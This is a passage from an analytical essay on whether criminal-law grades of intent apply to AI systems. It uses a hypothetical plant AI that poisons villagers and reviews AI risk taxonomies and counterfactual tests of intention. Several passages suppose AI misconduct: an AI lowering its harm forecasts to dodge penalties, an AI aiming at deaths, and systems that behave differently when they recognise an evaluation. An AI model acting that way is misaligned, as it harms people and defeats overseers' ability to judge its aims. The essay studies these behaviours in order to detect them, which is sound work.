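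Sorting by-products by foresight, rather than calling them all side effects, helps with repairs because the AIs in different rows have different faults. The AI that forecasts 0.999 has an accurate model of the river but gives the villagers too little weight, so a penalty for deaths might change its decision. The same penalty would do little for an AI that forecasts nothing, unless its training included some deaths it could learn from. That AI needs a better model of the river, sensors downstream, or an engineer who checks its plans.

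An AI could also learn to game this division. If developers penalised it for acting when it forecast a high probability of harm, it might learn to lower its forecasts instead of changing its actions. Ashton thinks algorithms could conceivably misjudge likelihoods in this way to avoid intending a crime. People do something similar when they avoid confirming what they suspect, and courts sometimes treat this wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. Investigators with access to an AI system have an advantage over a jury, because they can compare the system's forecast with the evidence it had.

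### A deliberate attempt with one chance in a thousand

Once an AI aims at a result, the probability of that result matters much less to the grade of mens rea. Suppose the AI in version B tries an untested compound that it thinks has a 0.001 chance of killing the petitioners, and the compound kills them. The killing is purposeful, like that of the assassin who expects to miss. If the compound fails, a human who did the same would have committed attempted murder.

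The grades therefore depend on more than probability. Ashton ranks them from strict liability at the bottom to direct intent at the top, with blame increasing as the definitions become stricter. A death that someone aims at, with a probability of 0.001, falls in the top grade, above a side effect with a probability of 0.999. Under the Code, proof of purpose also satisfies a charge of recklessness, but this requires a special rule because a one-in-a-thousand chance might not otherwise count as a substantial risk.

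The order is reasonable for assigning blame, but for a single release of poison it is almost the reverse of the order of danger, because the side effect is about a thousand times as likely to kill. Repetition narrows the gap. After 693 independent attempts, each with a 0.001 chance of success, it is more likely than not that at least one has succeeded, and software can easily make that many attempts. An AI that aims at the deaths also has a reason to improve the compound after each failure, whereas the AI in version C has no reason to make its waste more poisonous, though it may go on dumping for years.

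A safety team would benefit from recording the forecast and the aim separately, because the forecast better predicts what will happen in this release, while the aim better predicts what the AI will do if the release doesn't work.

### Where ethics and English law draw the main line

Double effect and English murder law disagree most clearly about the AI that forecasts the deaths with probability 0.999. Double effect mainly distinguishes means from side effects, so it separates version B from every form of version C. English murder law groups near-certain side effects with means, and separates both from side effects that are merely risky. Under *Woollin*, a jury could find that an AI forecasting 0.999 intended the deaths, and could convict it of murder like the AIs in versions A and B. If the forecast were 0.2, a jury could not find intent, and a human defendant would face manslaughter at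 most.

Likelihood still matters in double effect, as part of the proportionality condition. A very likely side effect needs a stronger justification than an unlikely one, but being likely never makes it intended.

Double effect and murder law treat near-certain harms differently, and each treatment suits its purpose. If double effect counted these harms as intended, it would forbid the strategic bomber to attack even when the military reason was overwhelming, and would lose much of its value as guidance for people who face hard choices. The man who blows up an airliner for the insurance money faces no such choice, yet he would not be a murderer if murder law ignored near-certain harms.

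The two lines mark different dangers in AI systems. An AI that crosses the first line aims at the harm, so it will look for another way to cause it if someone blocks it. An AI that crosses only the second foresees the harm without aiming at it, so it won't look for another way. But it already has the information needed to prevent the harm, and a monitor that could read its forecasts might raise the alarm.

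### Where the grades fit badly

The middle two grades, knowledge and recklessness, assume an agent that predicts the results of its actions. A model-free system may not. It might store one number for each action in each situation, an estimate of the total reward that will follow. If the number for opening the valve is 87, that number doesn't distinguish the extra product from the deaths. Such a system can't be practically certain that people will die, or aware of a risk that they will, so it can't act knowingly or recklessly.

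A model-free system might still behave as if it had a purpose. Suppose its training rewarded poisonings that ended petitions, and it learned to switch methods whenever one stopped working. By Nagel's description of aiming, this system aims at the harm, although it has never predicted any harm. It could then qualify for the top grade or the bottom one but neither of those in between, which would be a very odd result for a human defendant. Whether the top grade is right depends on whether intention requires foresight, as legal definitions generally assume. People also act from habit without predicting anything, as when a commuter drives home while thinking about something else. But the commuter could say where the road leads if asked, whereas a model-free system has no such knowledge.

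Negligence doesn't require the AI to have forecast anything, but the difficulty is that it requires a standard for what the AI should have noticed. The Code's standard is a reasonable person in the actor's situation. Ashton asks whether courts would have to replace this with a "reasonable algorithm", an idea he takes from the legal scholar Ryan Abbott.

The choice of standard can decide the case. A competent engineer would have put the risk at the plant at 0.2, so the AI was negligent by a human standard. If most plant-control systems of its type never model the river, it was not negligent by the standard of a typical algorithm. If a newer system would have put the risk at 0.6, the failure looks worse by that system's standard than by the human one. Under a standard based on the typical algorithm, faults that the whole industry shares would not count as negligence, while a standard based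 on the best algorithm would change with every new release. A single standard for people and machines also has a drawback, which Abbott has discussed for self-driving cars. Human drivers would be held to an increasingly strict standard as the cars improved. For judging an AI that does work people used to do, the competent human seems the best starting point, since the villagers were entitled to at least that much care before the AI arrived. That standard would become too lenient once machines could reliably notice dangers that people miss.

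Recklessness raises a subtler problem, because a person who *consciously disregards* a risk seems to feel some pull against going ahead and to override it. The manager with the laboratory reports knows that the danger is a reason to stop. An optimizer whose objective has no term for human life may have no such pull to override. Its forecast of 0.2 is correct but has no bearing on its decision.

We can avoid the problem by reading "disregards" thinly, to mean only that the agent had the forecast and acted anyway. Lawyers could accept this, since a callous defendant shouldn't escape a charge of recklessness by showing that he felt no qualms. But even the thin reading requires that whatever chose the action had access to the forecast. One AI might weigh the risk of deaths and find that the extra product outweighs it. Another might read the forecast and give it no weight. In a third, a water-quality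 module might produce the forecast but never pass it to the part that operates the valve. This last AI resembles a company whose laboratory staff know about the danger but whose manager has never seen the report. Calling all three reckless would hide the fact that they need different repairs, just as calling all by-products side effects does.

### Extreme indifference and the indifferent optimizer

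The Code's category of extreme-indifference murder seems to fit the AI that multiplies harm by zero. Under section 210.2, a killing is murder if the killer acts purposely or knowingly, or if he acts recklessly "under circumstances manifesting extreme indifference to the value of human life". Other reckless killings are manslaughter. The usual examples of extreme indifference are people who fire into an occupied house or a crowd without aiming at anyone.

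An AI's indifference to harm can be measured by how much weight it gives that harm. Suppose that the faster process earns the plant's AI 100 points and that a poisoning would kill 400 villagers. One AI loses a point for each death it expects, and another loses nothing. If the probability of a poisoning is 0.2, the first AI expects to lose 80 points, so it dumps the waste, as does the second. Someone who saw only this decision would say that both took the same unjustified risk. An engineer could tell them apart by raising the forecast probability. The first AI would stop dumping above 0.25, but the second would continue even at 0.999.

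Indifference therefore describes the second AI better than conscious disregard does, because indifference requires no inner struggle. The term also points to the weight the AI gives to lives, which a developer would need to change. An AI can be extremely indifferent even if it gives lives some weight. The first AI would knowingly kill 99 people for its 100 points, and few juries would think it valued human life.

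But the category is narrower than its name suggests, because it still requires recklessness. An AI that forecasts nothing can't qualify, however little weight it would have given the villagers' lives. If the AI forecasts their deaths with a probability of 0.999, the category adds nothing, because knowledge is already enough for murder.

Indifference also doesn't separate means from side effects. The AI in version B, like the one in version C, gives the villagers' lives no weight, and it kills them because their deaths are useful. Only the AI in version A isn't indifferent to whether the villagers live, because it counts their deaths as success. Sorting by indifference would put versions B and C together, although of the two, only the AI in version B aims at the deaths.

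Applying this category to an AI also raises a moral problem. A human killer's indifference is shocking because we expect people to care about one another, and he could have cared. A thermostat is indifferent to human life too, but nobody blames it. If the plant's AI is more like a thermostat than a person in this respect, section 210.2 describes how it makes decisions, which seems useful for finding a fault in an optimizer, but doesn't justify the blame that normally goes with a murder conviction.

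### Whose intent the AI taxonomies record

Several classifications of AI risk already use words such as "intentional", but they apply them to different people and to different states of mind.

The broadest is the database that Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) describe in *The AI Risk Repository*. Its March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Where they had enough information, the researchers classified each risk by which entity causes it, whether it is intentional and when it arises. The entity can be a human or an AI, so this scheme can record an AI's intent. A risk is intentional if it is an *expected* outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is unexpected.

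This definition depends on foresight, not aim. Versions A and B are intentional under it, and so is version C at 0.999, because the AI expected the deaths. The repository's line is therefore close to the one in English murder law, since it groups expected by-products with means and separates them from other by-products. Version C at 0.2 is hard to place, because people don't normally say they expect something they think has a one-in-five chance of happening.

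Slattery and colleagues attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, and classed 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. The figures on intent combine human and AI causes, and they count the kinds of risk that writers have described, not events. The researchers also coded each risk as it was presented in its source, without inferring intent. The even split therefore does not show that AI systems will intend half of the harm they do.

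Critch and Russell classify AI harms partly by the intentions of the AI's creators. In their decision tree, they first ask whether any unified group is accountable for the technology. If so, they ask whether that group expected a major impact on society, expected a substantial risk of harm, and intended harm. If the creators expected the risk but did not intend harm, the case falls under "willful indifference", where harm such as pollution or misinformation is a side effect of pursuing profit or influence. If they intended harm, it falls under criminal or state weaponisation.

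This tree follows the Code's grades more closely than the other taxonomies do. Weaponisation corresponds to purpose, and willful indifference covers both knowledge and recklessness. An impact that was bigger or worse than the creators expected could be negligence or an accident, depending on what they should have foreseen. But the tree classifies harms only by the creators' state of mind, and a different classification can be correct for the system. In the story Critch and Russell use to illustrate willful indifference, a company's automated testing system learns that it can gain users by making them cause problems for one another that only the company's products can solve. Some employees object, an outside audit finds the system too opaque to prove anything, and the company carries on. The company treats the harm to users as a side effect of growth, but for the system it is a means to growth.

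The tree records no intention where no unified group is accountable. Critch and Russell's example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and briefly wiped over a trillion dollars off the US stock market. They criticise an earlier taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy for assuming that an AI's creators share a single intention. Slattery and colleagues based their causal scheme on Yampolskiy's but added a category for risks with an unclear or mixed cause.

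*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) classifies harm by AI agents according to the intent of the operator, the person or company that deploys the agent. Harm is intentional if a malicious operator uses an agent to cause it, and unintentional if the operator does not seek it. The paper's goal is to trace a harmful agent to the account that runs it. Recording the operator's intent is sensible for that purpose, because a malicious operator, unlike a careless one, will try to remove the tracing signals.

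The resulting labels can be surprising to a reader who is thinking about the agent itself. In one of Chocron and colleagues' examples, a company tells an agent to reduce the number of customers who cancel. The agent finds that guilt-inducing messages work well and escalates to harassment. The harassment helps the agent reach its target, but the taxonomy classes it as unintentional harm because the company never wanted it. The taxonomy lists "harmful intermediate objectives" as one source of unintentional harm, although an intermediate objective is what criminal lawyers call a means. Chocron and colleagues also put in this category an agent that steals data because an attacker planted an instruction on a web page. The operator is innocent in that case, but the attacker wanted the harm, so the "unintentional" category can include harm that someone wanted.

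| Taxonomy | Whose intent it records | Main test | Version B, if the owners foresaw no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues | The human or AI that causes the risk | Was the outcome expected? | Intentional |
| Critch and Russell | The AI's creators | What did they expect, and did they intend harm? | Worse than expected |
| Chocron and colleagues | The operator | Did the operator seek the harm? | Unintentional |

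(The entry for Critch and Russell assumes that the plant's owners built the AI and that the poisoning is large enough to count as harm to a society.) The labels differ even though the AI does the same thing in every row. They would also differ if the owners had foreseen that the deaths were nearly certain and let the AI continue to get the extra product. Critch and Russell would then classify the harm as willful indifference, but Chocron and colleagues would still classify it as unintentional because the owners did not seek it. Chocron and colleagues classify harm by the operator's aim, as double effect would, whereas the repository classifies it by foresight. Statistics on "intentional" AI harm from these two schemes would therefore not be comparable.

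Other frameworks hardly allow for an AI's own intent. *Astra* (2026) also has an intent factor, but it attributes harm from intentional human action to the end user. Its example of intentional harm is state-sponsored disinformation, and its example of unintentional harm is a healthcare chatbot that spreads misinformation because of poor data.

*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes measuring the AI system itself. Evaluators would score its behaviour from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, persistence over time and coherence, and the average would set the level of human oversight. Chiappetta and Mahari say the method still needs validation. Scoring purpose and foresight separately makes sense because the four grades depend on both, but averaging loses the distinction. A system that scores 4 for purpose and 1 for foresight gets the same average as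 one that scores 1 and 4, if their other scores match. Chiappetta and Mahari partly allow for this by suggesting different safeguards for different profiles, such as limits on long-running tasks for a persistent system with little foresight. But they define "purpose" as pursuing any stable objective. The AIs in versions A and B, and the one in version C that forecasts 0.999, all pursue a stable objective and foresee the deaths, so they could receive identical scores on every dimension.

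## The view that a counterfactual test can find intentions in AI systems

To find out whether an AI system aimed at the villagers' deaths or only at output, its owners need a test that works on one result at a time. A score for how purposeful the system is overall would not distinguish the two. Several researchers have proposed a counterfactual test, in which the tester changes a single result, in thought or in an experiment, and asks whether the system would still act as it did. The tester can suppose either that the result would not follow from the act or that it would happen whatever the system did.

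### Whether the action would have failed

In *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, a chapter of his book on criminal liability, Duff distinguishes intended effects from foreseen side effects by considering whether the action would fail if the effect did not occur. An intended effect gives the agent at least part of her reason for acting, so the action at least partly fails without it. A foreseen side effect gives her no reason to act, so the action can succeed whether or not it occurs.

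By this test, a man who bombs an aircraft to collect the insurance on its cargo intends the payout, because his plan fails if the insurer refuses to pay. He does not intend the deaths, because the plan would still work if every passenger survived.

The test counts fewer outcomes as intended than ordinary speech does. In *Moloney*, the 1985 murder case that Duff found ambiguous, Lord Bridge imagined a man who escapes his pursuers by boarding a plane that he knows is going to Manchester. Lord Bridge thought that the man clearly intends to go to Manchester, even if it is the last place he wants to be. But the man would still have escaped if the pilot had diverted to Leeds. Under the test, arriving in Manchester is therefore a near-certain side effect of the escape, and the man intends it only obliquely.

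A further problem with AI systems is that an action fails only relative to a goal, and a misaligned system's goal is what the tester is trying to discover. The formal versions of the test are based on the agent's choices rather than on whether its action failed.

### Guaranteeing the result

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner published a formal definition of intention in 2018. To test whether an agent intends a result, they suppose that the result is guaranteed and ask whether some other action would then suit the agent just as well. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines this definition and illustrates the idea with a woman who waters her plants. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would stop watering them, so she waters them intending to make them grow.

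Ward and colleagues' definition uses a causal influence model, a diagram with equations that links an agent's decision to its outcomes and its utility. Utility is a number for how good the agent finds what happens, and expected utility (EU) is its average over everything that chance might bring. Let π be the policy that the agent follows, π̂ an alternative it could have followed, and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intends Y if

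EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π)

and no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the inequality. In words, if Y were guaranteed, the alternative would be at least as good for the agent as what it actually did. Getting Y is then its reason for choosing π over π̂.

Suppose bombing the aircraft is worth 10 to the cargo's owner, all of it from the insurance, and not bombing it is worth 0.

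| What we guarantee | Bombing yields | Not bombing yields | Did he intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 | |
| The payout | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| The explosion | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| The deaths | 10 | 0 | No |

If the payout is guaranteed, the bomber has no reason to plant the bomb. The same is true if the plane is going to explode anyway, because the explosion brings the payout. The test therefore counts the explosion as intended, even though he wants it only as a means. But if a gas leak were going to kill everyone on board and leave the cargo intact, he would still need the bomb to get the payout. Guaranteeing both the payout and the deaths also makes not bombing worth 10, but guaranteeing the payout alone is enough, so the rule about smaller sets excludes the deaths from what he intends.

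The test gives the same result if he regrets the deaths. If they lower his utility by 3, bombing yields 7. With the payout guaranteed, not bombing would yield 10, so he would not bomb, which means he intended the payout. With the deaths guaranteed, not bombing would yield −3, so he would still bomb, which means he did not intend the deaths.

Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, applies the 2018 definition to the same case and also finds that the bomber did not directly intend the deaths. However, he notes that the calculation requires a utility for a world in which the insurer pays although the plane never exploded, which is impossible under the model's own equations. It is easy to guess how a human fraudster would value such a payout, but it may be much harder to say what value a trained system would give to a situation that could never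 arise.

Testing for intention by guaranteeing a result can give a different answer from testing by removing it. One example is the AI that dumps waste only because it forecasts that nobody will survive to sue. If dumping is worth 10 and a lawsuit would cost 20, then without the deaths dumping would yield −10 and the AI would not do it, so a tester who removes the deaths will conclude that the AI intended them. But if something else were certain to kill the villagers, the AI would still dump, because only dumping brings the 10. By Ward and colleagues' inequality, it relied on the deaths without intending them, a distinction also drawn by Kamm's doctrine of triple effect. The AI in version B, by contrast, could leave the valve shut if something else were going to stop the petitioners. Guaranteeing the result is therefore the better test of whether an AI would steer towards a harm, although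 removing it still helps to show what the AI's plan depends on.

### Two faults in the 2018 definition

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition has two stages. The first finds the variables the agent meant to affect, using much the same inequality. The second identifies which value of each variable the agent meant to bring about. That value must be possible given the action, and it must be the best of the possible values for the agent. Ashton notes that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit this last requirement is sometimes extreme.

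Ward and colleagues show that the 2018 definition can attribute an intention to bring about something beyond the agent's control, and can miss the outcome that explains the agent's choice. Their example is an algorithm that recommends videos and gains utility when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which the algorithm cannot influence. Because this is the best outcome for the algorithm, the definition implies that it intends the user to "watch" while asleep, but not that it intends the ordinary watching it chose the videos to produce. Similarly, if a bomber's insurer might pay in full or only in part, the definition implies that the bomber intends only the full payment.

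To remedy this, Ward and colleagues guarantee an outcome only in particular *settings*, each of which is one complete way for the chance events to turn out. In their example, a spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. She intentionally causes a submarine to enter the minefield in settings where it receives and follows her signal, but not in settings where the signal is lost and the submarine wanders in by chance, because it would have gone there whatever she did. The set of settings must also be as small as possible, which excludes lucky results like the sleeping user.

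Ward and colleagues prove that, on their definition, an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision caused that outcome according to its own model of the world, which may be wrong. They use a well-known philosophical example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him, loses control of the car from nerves, and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian.

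A second result lets an engineer rule out some intentions from the diagram alone. An agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility, the same condition that earlier work had found for an "instrumental control incentive". If the bomber is indifferent to the passengers, no arrow leads from their deaths to his utility, so he cannot intend the deaths, whatever numbers are used. If he cares whether they die, the arrow exists, and the engineer has to calculate whether he intends their deaths.

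### Ashton's legal definitions

The inequality detects only direct intention, so the bomber does not count as intending to kill, although an English jury could convict him of murder. Ashton wanted definitions that a court might accept, so he started from the case law. On his definition, an agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action can cause the result, and aims at the result. It also directly intends any necessary means, such as the explosion.

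The condition on aim is the weak point, because Ashton allows a tester to infer an aim whenever the agent had another option that it expected to be less likely to cause the result. He defends this by saying that courts already make the same inference about someone who points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires. But the bomber could have stayed at home, which would have been less likely to kill the passengers, so the condition, read literally, means that he directly intended their deaths. It also means that a motorist directly intends any foreseeable accident that she could have made less likely by walking. This would erase the line between direct and oblique intention. It seems better to require an actual aim and to use something like Ward and colleagues' inequality to find it.

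Ashton's definition of oblique intention does not have this problem. The agent must already intend some other result. It then obliquely intends a side effect if it considers the side effect almost certain, given either the action alone or the action together with the intended result. In the formal version, Ashton sets a confidence threshold C between 0 and 1 and requires that

P(side effect, given the action) > C, or P(side effect, given the action and the intended result) > C.

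His bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off, so the first probability is 0.015, too low to meet any sensible threshold. The second is 1, because the insurer pays only if the plane explodes, and if it explodes everyone dies. The clause therefore covers the deaths, as the Law Commission's 1993 wording was meant to. It would cover them even if the police had sold the bomber a fake, provided he thought it might work, because only his own estimates count.

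The oblique clause does not mention utility, so an investigator who can read a system's forecasts may be able to apply the first half of the clause without knowing what the system was trying to achieve. The clause also covers trivial side effects. Ashton points out that the bomber obliquely intends not to go shopping that day, though this doesn't matter in court, because a court asks only about results that the law prohibits.

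### From an agent's model to its behaviour

The test described so far requires the agent's utilities and its model of the world, which we usually don't have for a large neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore also give a behavioural version that doesn't require the tester to know the system's utilities. The tester records what the system does, then guarantees an outcome and checks whether the behaviour changes. If it does, and no smaller set of guaranteed outcomes would have changed it, the system behaviourally intended that outcome.

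They prove that the behavioural and subjective versions agree if the system satisfies two assumptions. The first is that it is *robustly optimal*, meaning it chooses the policy with the highest expected utility however the tester changes the environment. The second is that it prefers its original policy to the alternative only when the original is strictly better. The aircraft case shows why they need the second assumption. Once the payout is guaranteed, bombing and not bombing are both worth 10. A bomber who broke the tie by bombing anyway would behave as before, so the tester would miss his intention.

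Guaranteeing Y doesn't change the value of π, because π would have produced Y anyway. So if the system switches to π̂, then π̂ must now be at least as good as π, which is what the inequality requires. Conversely, if the inequality holds, π is no longer strictly better than π̂, and a system that satisfies both assumptions will abandon π.

The behavioural version applies to a very wide range of systems. A thermostat that leaves the heating off when the sun has already warmed the room to twenty degrees passes the test for intending that temperature. Ward and colleagues accept this, but say that attributing intentions to a system is more appropriate the better we can model it as a rational agent.

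### A coin-collecting agent and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues first apply the behavioural test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Earlier researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The agent did this even when the coin was directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin wherever it was, and stopped heading for the end of the level when the coin was in front of it. Ward and colleagues conclude that this second agent intended to get the coin.

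Putting a coin within reach is a slightly weaker change than guaranteeing that the agent gets one, since it still has to pick the coin up. But the example shows why the test is useful. On the original levels, an agent that wanted coins would have behaved the same as one that wanted to reach the right-hand end, so the developers could have watched the agent succeed thousands of times without learning which it wanted.

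The other system Ward and colleagues tested was GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. In one case, a user who might have been having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call emergency services and not to self-treat. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, unless the user was allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user medical help.

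In another case they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". Asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already mentioned a banana, it just agreed that a banana was a good choice. If the user had mentioned an apple, it kept hinting, so it did not intend to make the user say "apple". The researchers then added a rule that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4's written reasoning named "monkey" as the first step, and once the user had said it, GPT-4 moved on to "banana". It had treated getting the user to say "monkey" as a means, and under the test this counted as intended.

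The test gave the wrong result in the last case. A user asked GPT-4 to translate foreign-language instructions for making something dangerous, and it did. When the user also named the thing and said they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Since guaranteeing the user's knowledge changed GPT-4's behaviour, the test implies that it had translated the text *in order to* give the user that knowledge. This is very hard to believe of a model trained to be harmless.

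Ward and colleagues offer two explanations for GPT-4's refusal. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named it, much as Louis did not recognise his uncle. In that case it did not intend the user to gain the knowledge. Or it may have recognised them all along, and the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. They think it may then have intended to give the user the knowledge. The added sentence told GPT-4 that the user already knew how to make the dangerous thing, but it also named the thing. A tester could separate these two changes by having the user name the thing without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the name would explain the refusal and the test would give no evidence of an intention to teach.

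The ambulance case has a milder version of the same problem. The added sentence guarantees medical help, but it also implies that someone has already acted on the advice the model was about to give. A system that had only learned which replies suit which messages might change its answer too. Ward and colleagues call these cases demonstrations, and report individual exchanges rather than rates over many runs. GPT-4 is also several generations old. The results are better treated as early evidence about how to run such a test than as findings about what current models intend.

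### Mixed motives and the observer's diagram

Agents often act for several reasons. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, so that donating yields 7. If she would get one benefit anyway, keeping her money yields 4 and she still donates, but if she would get two anyway, keeping it yields 8 and she doesn't donate. Guaranteeing any two benefits is enough to stop her donating, and each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three. She does not intend to receive the charity's newsletter, because guaranteeing that as well would never change her choice.

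A tester who guaranteed only one benefit at a time would wrongly conclude that Alice intended none of them. A thorough tester would have to try every combination of outcomes, and 20 outcomes have more than a million combinations. Ward and colleagues say that such a check was infeasible even for CoinRun, so they claim only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own.

The rule about smaller sets can also hide a minor motive. Suppose the bomber hates one of the passengers, and her death is worth 1 to him on top of the 10 from the insurance. If the bomb costs him nothing, bombing yields 11. Guaranteeing the payout alone would not stop him, because not bombing would yield only 10, so the test finds that he intended both the payout and her death. Now suppose the bomb costs him 2, so that bombing yields 9. Guaranteeing the payout is then enough to stop him, and the test no longer counts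 her death as intended, although he wants it as much as before. By Duff's test, her survival would still be a partial failure. This gap is worrying for AI safety because a system that gave a small positive value to harm could pass the test whenever its main task was reason enough to act. The tester could look for such a motive by removing the main reward and seeing whether the system still causes the harm when doing so has little downside for it.

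The verdict also depends on how the observer draws the diagram. If the explosion and the deaths are separate variables, the bomber intends only the explosion. If a single variable covers "the loss of the plane and everyone on board", guaranteeing it brings the payout, so the bomber intends all of it, including the deaths. This is the closeness problem in mathematical form, and the equations do not determine which diagram is right. Ward and colleagues would use the diagram that matches the agent's own model, but that model is the hardest thing for us to see in a neural network.

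The observer also chooses the alternatives to compare with the AI's action. The AI in version C dumps waste to keep production going if the alternative is closing the plant, and to save money if the alternative is paying to send the waste elsewhere. Both answers are correct, so a report of what an AI intended should include the alternative the observer had in mind.

### Systems that are not robustly optimal

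No real system is robustly optimal, so the test can miss an intention or find one that is not there. The crude policy that opens the valve whenever a petition is under way might not change its behaviour if the petition were guaranteed to fail, so the test would find no intention to stop the petition. A language model's replies may depend on small details of wording, so they may change for reasons unrelated to the outcome that the tester guaranteed. Ward and colleagues count only changes in the meaning of a reply, but the translation case shows that this is not always enough. They argue that GPT-4 is approximately robust because it adapts to a wide range of tasks, but also say that it is unclear how far language models meet the assumption. Their definition also covers only one decision, although that decision can be the choice of a whole policy.

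Chiappetta and Mahari's five scores for "functional intentionality" might help a tester decide how far to trust the result. Evaluators would give the system planning problems and long tasks with software tools, then disturb or interrupt it to see whether it keeps to its plan. The average score determines the system's level, from 0 (below 1) to 4 (3.6 or more). In their example, a hypothetical assistant that drafts contracts and starts revisions unprompted scores about 3.0, which puts it on level 3, and they suggest that a lawyer should have to approve its key clauses.

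High scores for persistence and coherence would be some evidence that the system's changes of behaviour reflect its goals, but they would not identify any particular intention. Chiappetta and Mahari also warn that systems might simulate intentional structure during an evaluation without showing it reliably in use. The counterfactual test has the opposite problem, because a system that recognised the experiment might behave as if it had no interest in the harm.

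### What an observer can learn by watching

Running the experiment is sometimes impossible. Nobody can guarantee the villagers' deaths to see whether the AI then leaves the valve shut. An alternative is to watch the AI at work and infer how it would respond. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how far this can succeed under generous assumptions. They assume that the AI maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model, and that the observer sees its decisions, their results and the utility. They also assume that the AI is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the effect of every decision in the environment where the observer watches it.

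Even then, several internal models may fit the observations but recommend different actions once something changes. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. The hospital wants to use it for patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two possible internal models fit all the data equally well. For these patients, one gives the first treatment an average utility of 0.2 and the second 0.8, while the other gives the first 0.8 and the second 0.4. An observer cannot tell which model the AI has, or therefore which treatment it will choose.

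Without any observations, the AI's preference for the second treatment over the first could lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The observations narrow this range to between −0.4 and 0.8, so the AI could still prefer either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when an observer can rule out a decision, and show that watching the AI in several environments can tighten the range. If the observer knows only that some part of the environment will change, not how, no amount of data from the old environment can rule out anything.

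They apply the same reasoning to what an AI believes about the effects of its decisions. An observer can put upper and lower limits on how much harm the AI thinks a decision does compared with a default. Under one common definition of fairness, behaviour is always consistent with the AI believing its decision is fair, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour alone that it "intends" to be unfair.

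Ward and colleagues' theorem assumes that the tester can see how the system responds to every relevant change, so these results do not contradict it. Bellot and colleagues show what happens when the tester sees only a few environments. For lethal harms, the tester will usually have to make the changes in a simulation and then consider whether the system treats the simulation like the real plant.

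Misalignment makes prediction even harder, because the AI may have learned a proxy for the utility that the observer measures. In the medical example, suppose that when the measured utility indicates health, the AI's own standard does too at least 90% of the time. The range for its preference then widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's standard relates to the measured one, the range goes back to between −1 and 1, and the observer has learned nothing from watching the AI about which treatment it would choose.

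## The view that AI systems are risky agents without intentions

If outsiders can learn so little about an AI system's aims, courts may do better not to inquire into them. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, reach that conclusion about legal liability on the simpler ground that AI agents, or at least the ones that existed when they wrote, "do not have intentions in the way that humans do". They argue that the law should therefore judge the care taken by the people who build and use these agents.

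### Objective standards

Many laws make liability depend on what the defendant intended or knew. Ayres and Balkin worry that if a company gives a job to a program instead of an employee, and the program has no mental states, the company might escape liability for conduct that would have been unlawful if the employee had done it. They think nobody should owe other people less care because a machine has replaced a person.

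The law already deals with people whose intentions are hidden and with organisations that have none, sometimes by ascribing an intention to them. In tort law, which covers civil wrongs, a person who is substantially certain that an act will injure someone is treated as having wanted the injury. At other times the law applies an objective standard, under which a court compares the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of the defendant's state of mind.

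Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They would also have courts ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the AI had acted reasonably, in cases where a human defendant would be liable only for purpose, knowledge or recklessness. Some work, such as a trustee's, already demands more than reasonable care, and a company that gave such work to an AI would owe the same higher duty.

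Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give current AI programs the benefit of a subjective test of mental state, because the law's reasons for using one with humans don't apply to them. In the United States, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If the bar were lower, people might keep quiet about things that are true. Current AI programs have no liberty to protect, and the threat of a lawsuit can't frighten them into silence.

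The claim about intentions therefore matters less to their case than their title suggests. Even if the AI at the chemical plant intended things just as people do, the argument for holding its owners to an objective standard would be just as strong, unless the AI also had a claim to liberty.

Ayres and Balkin's main example is a language model that, when asked for a man's crimes, lists crimes that never happened. They compare the model to a badly designed product. A court would ask whether its developers had chosen the training material carefully, tested the model, filtered its output and warned users. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether the model was malicious. They also reject the comparison with a careless journalist, who should have checked the story before publishing, because language models don't work that way. The ordinary law would mostly still apply to the person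 who typed the request, who does have intentions.

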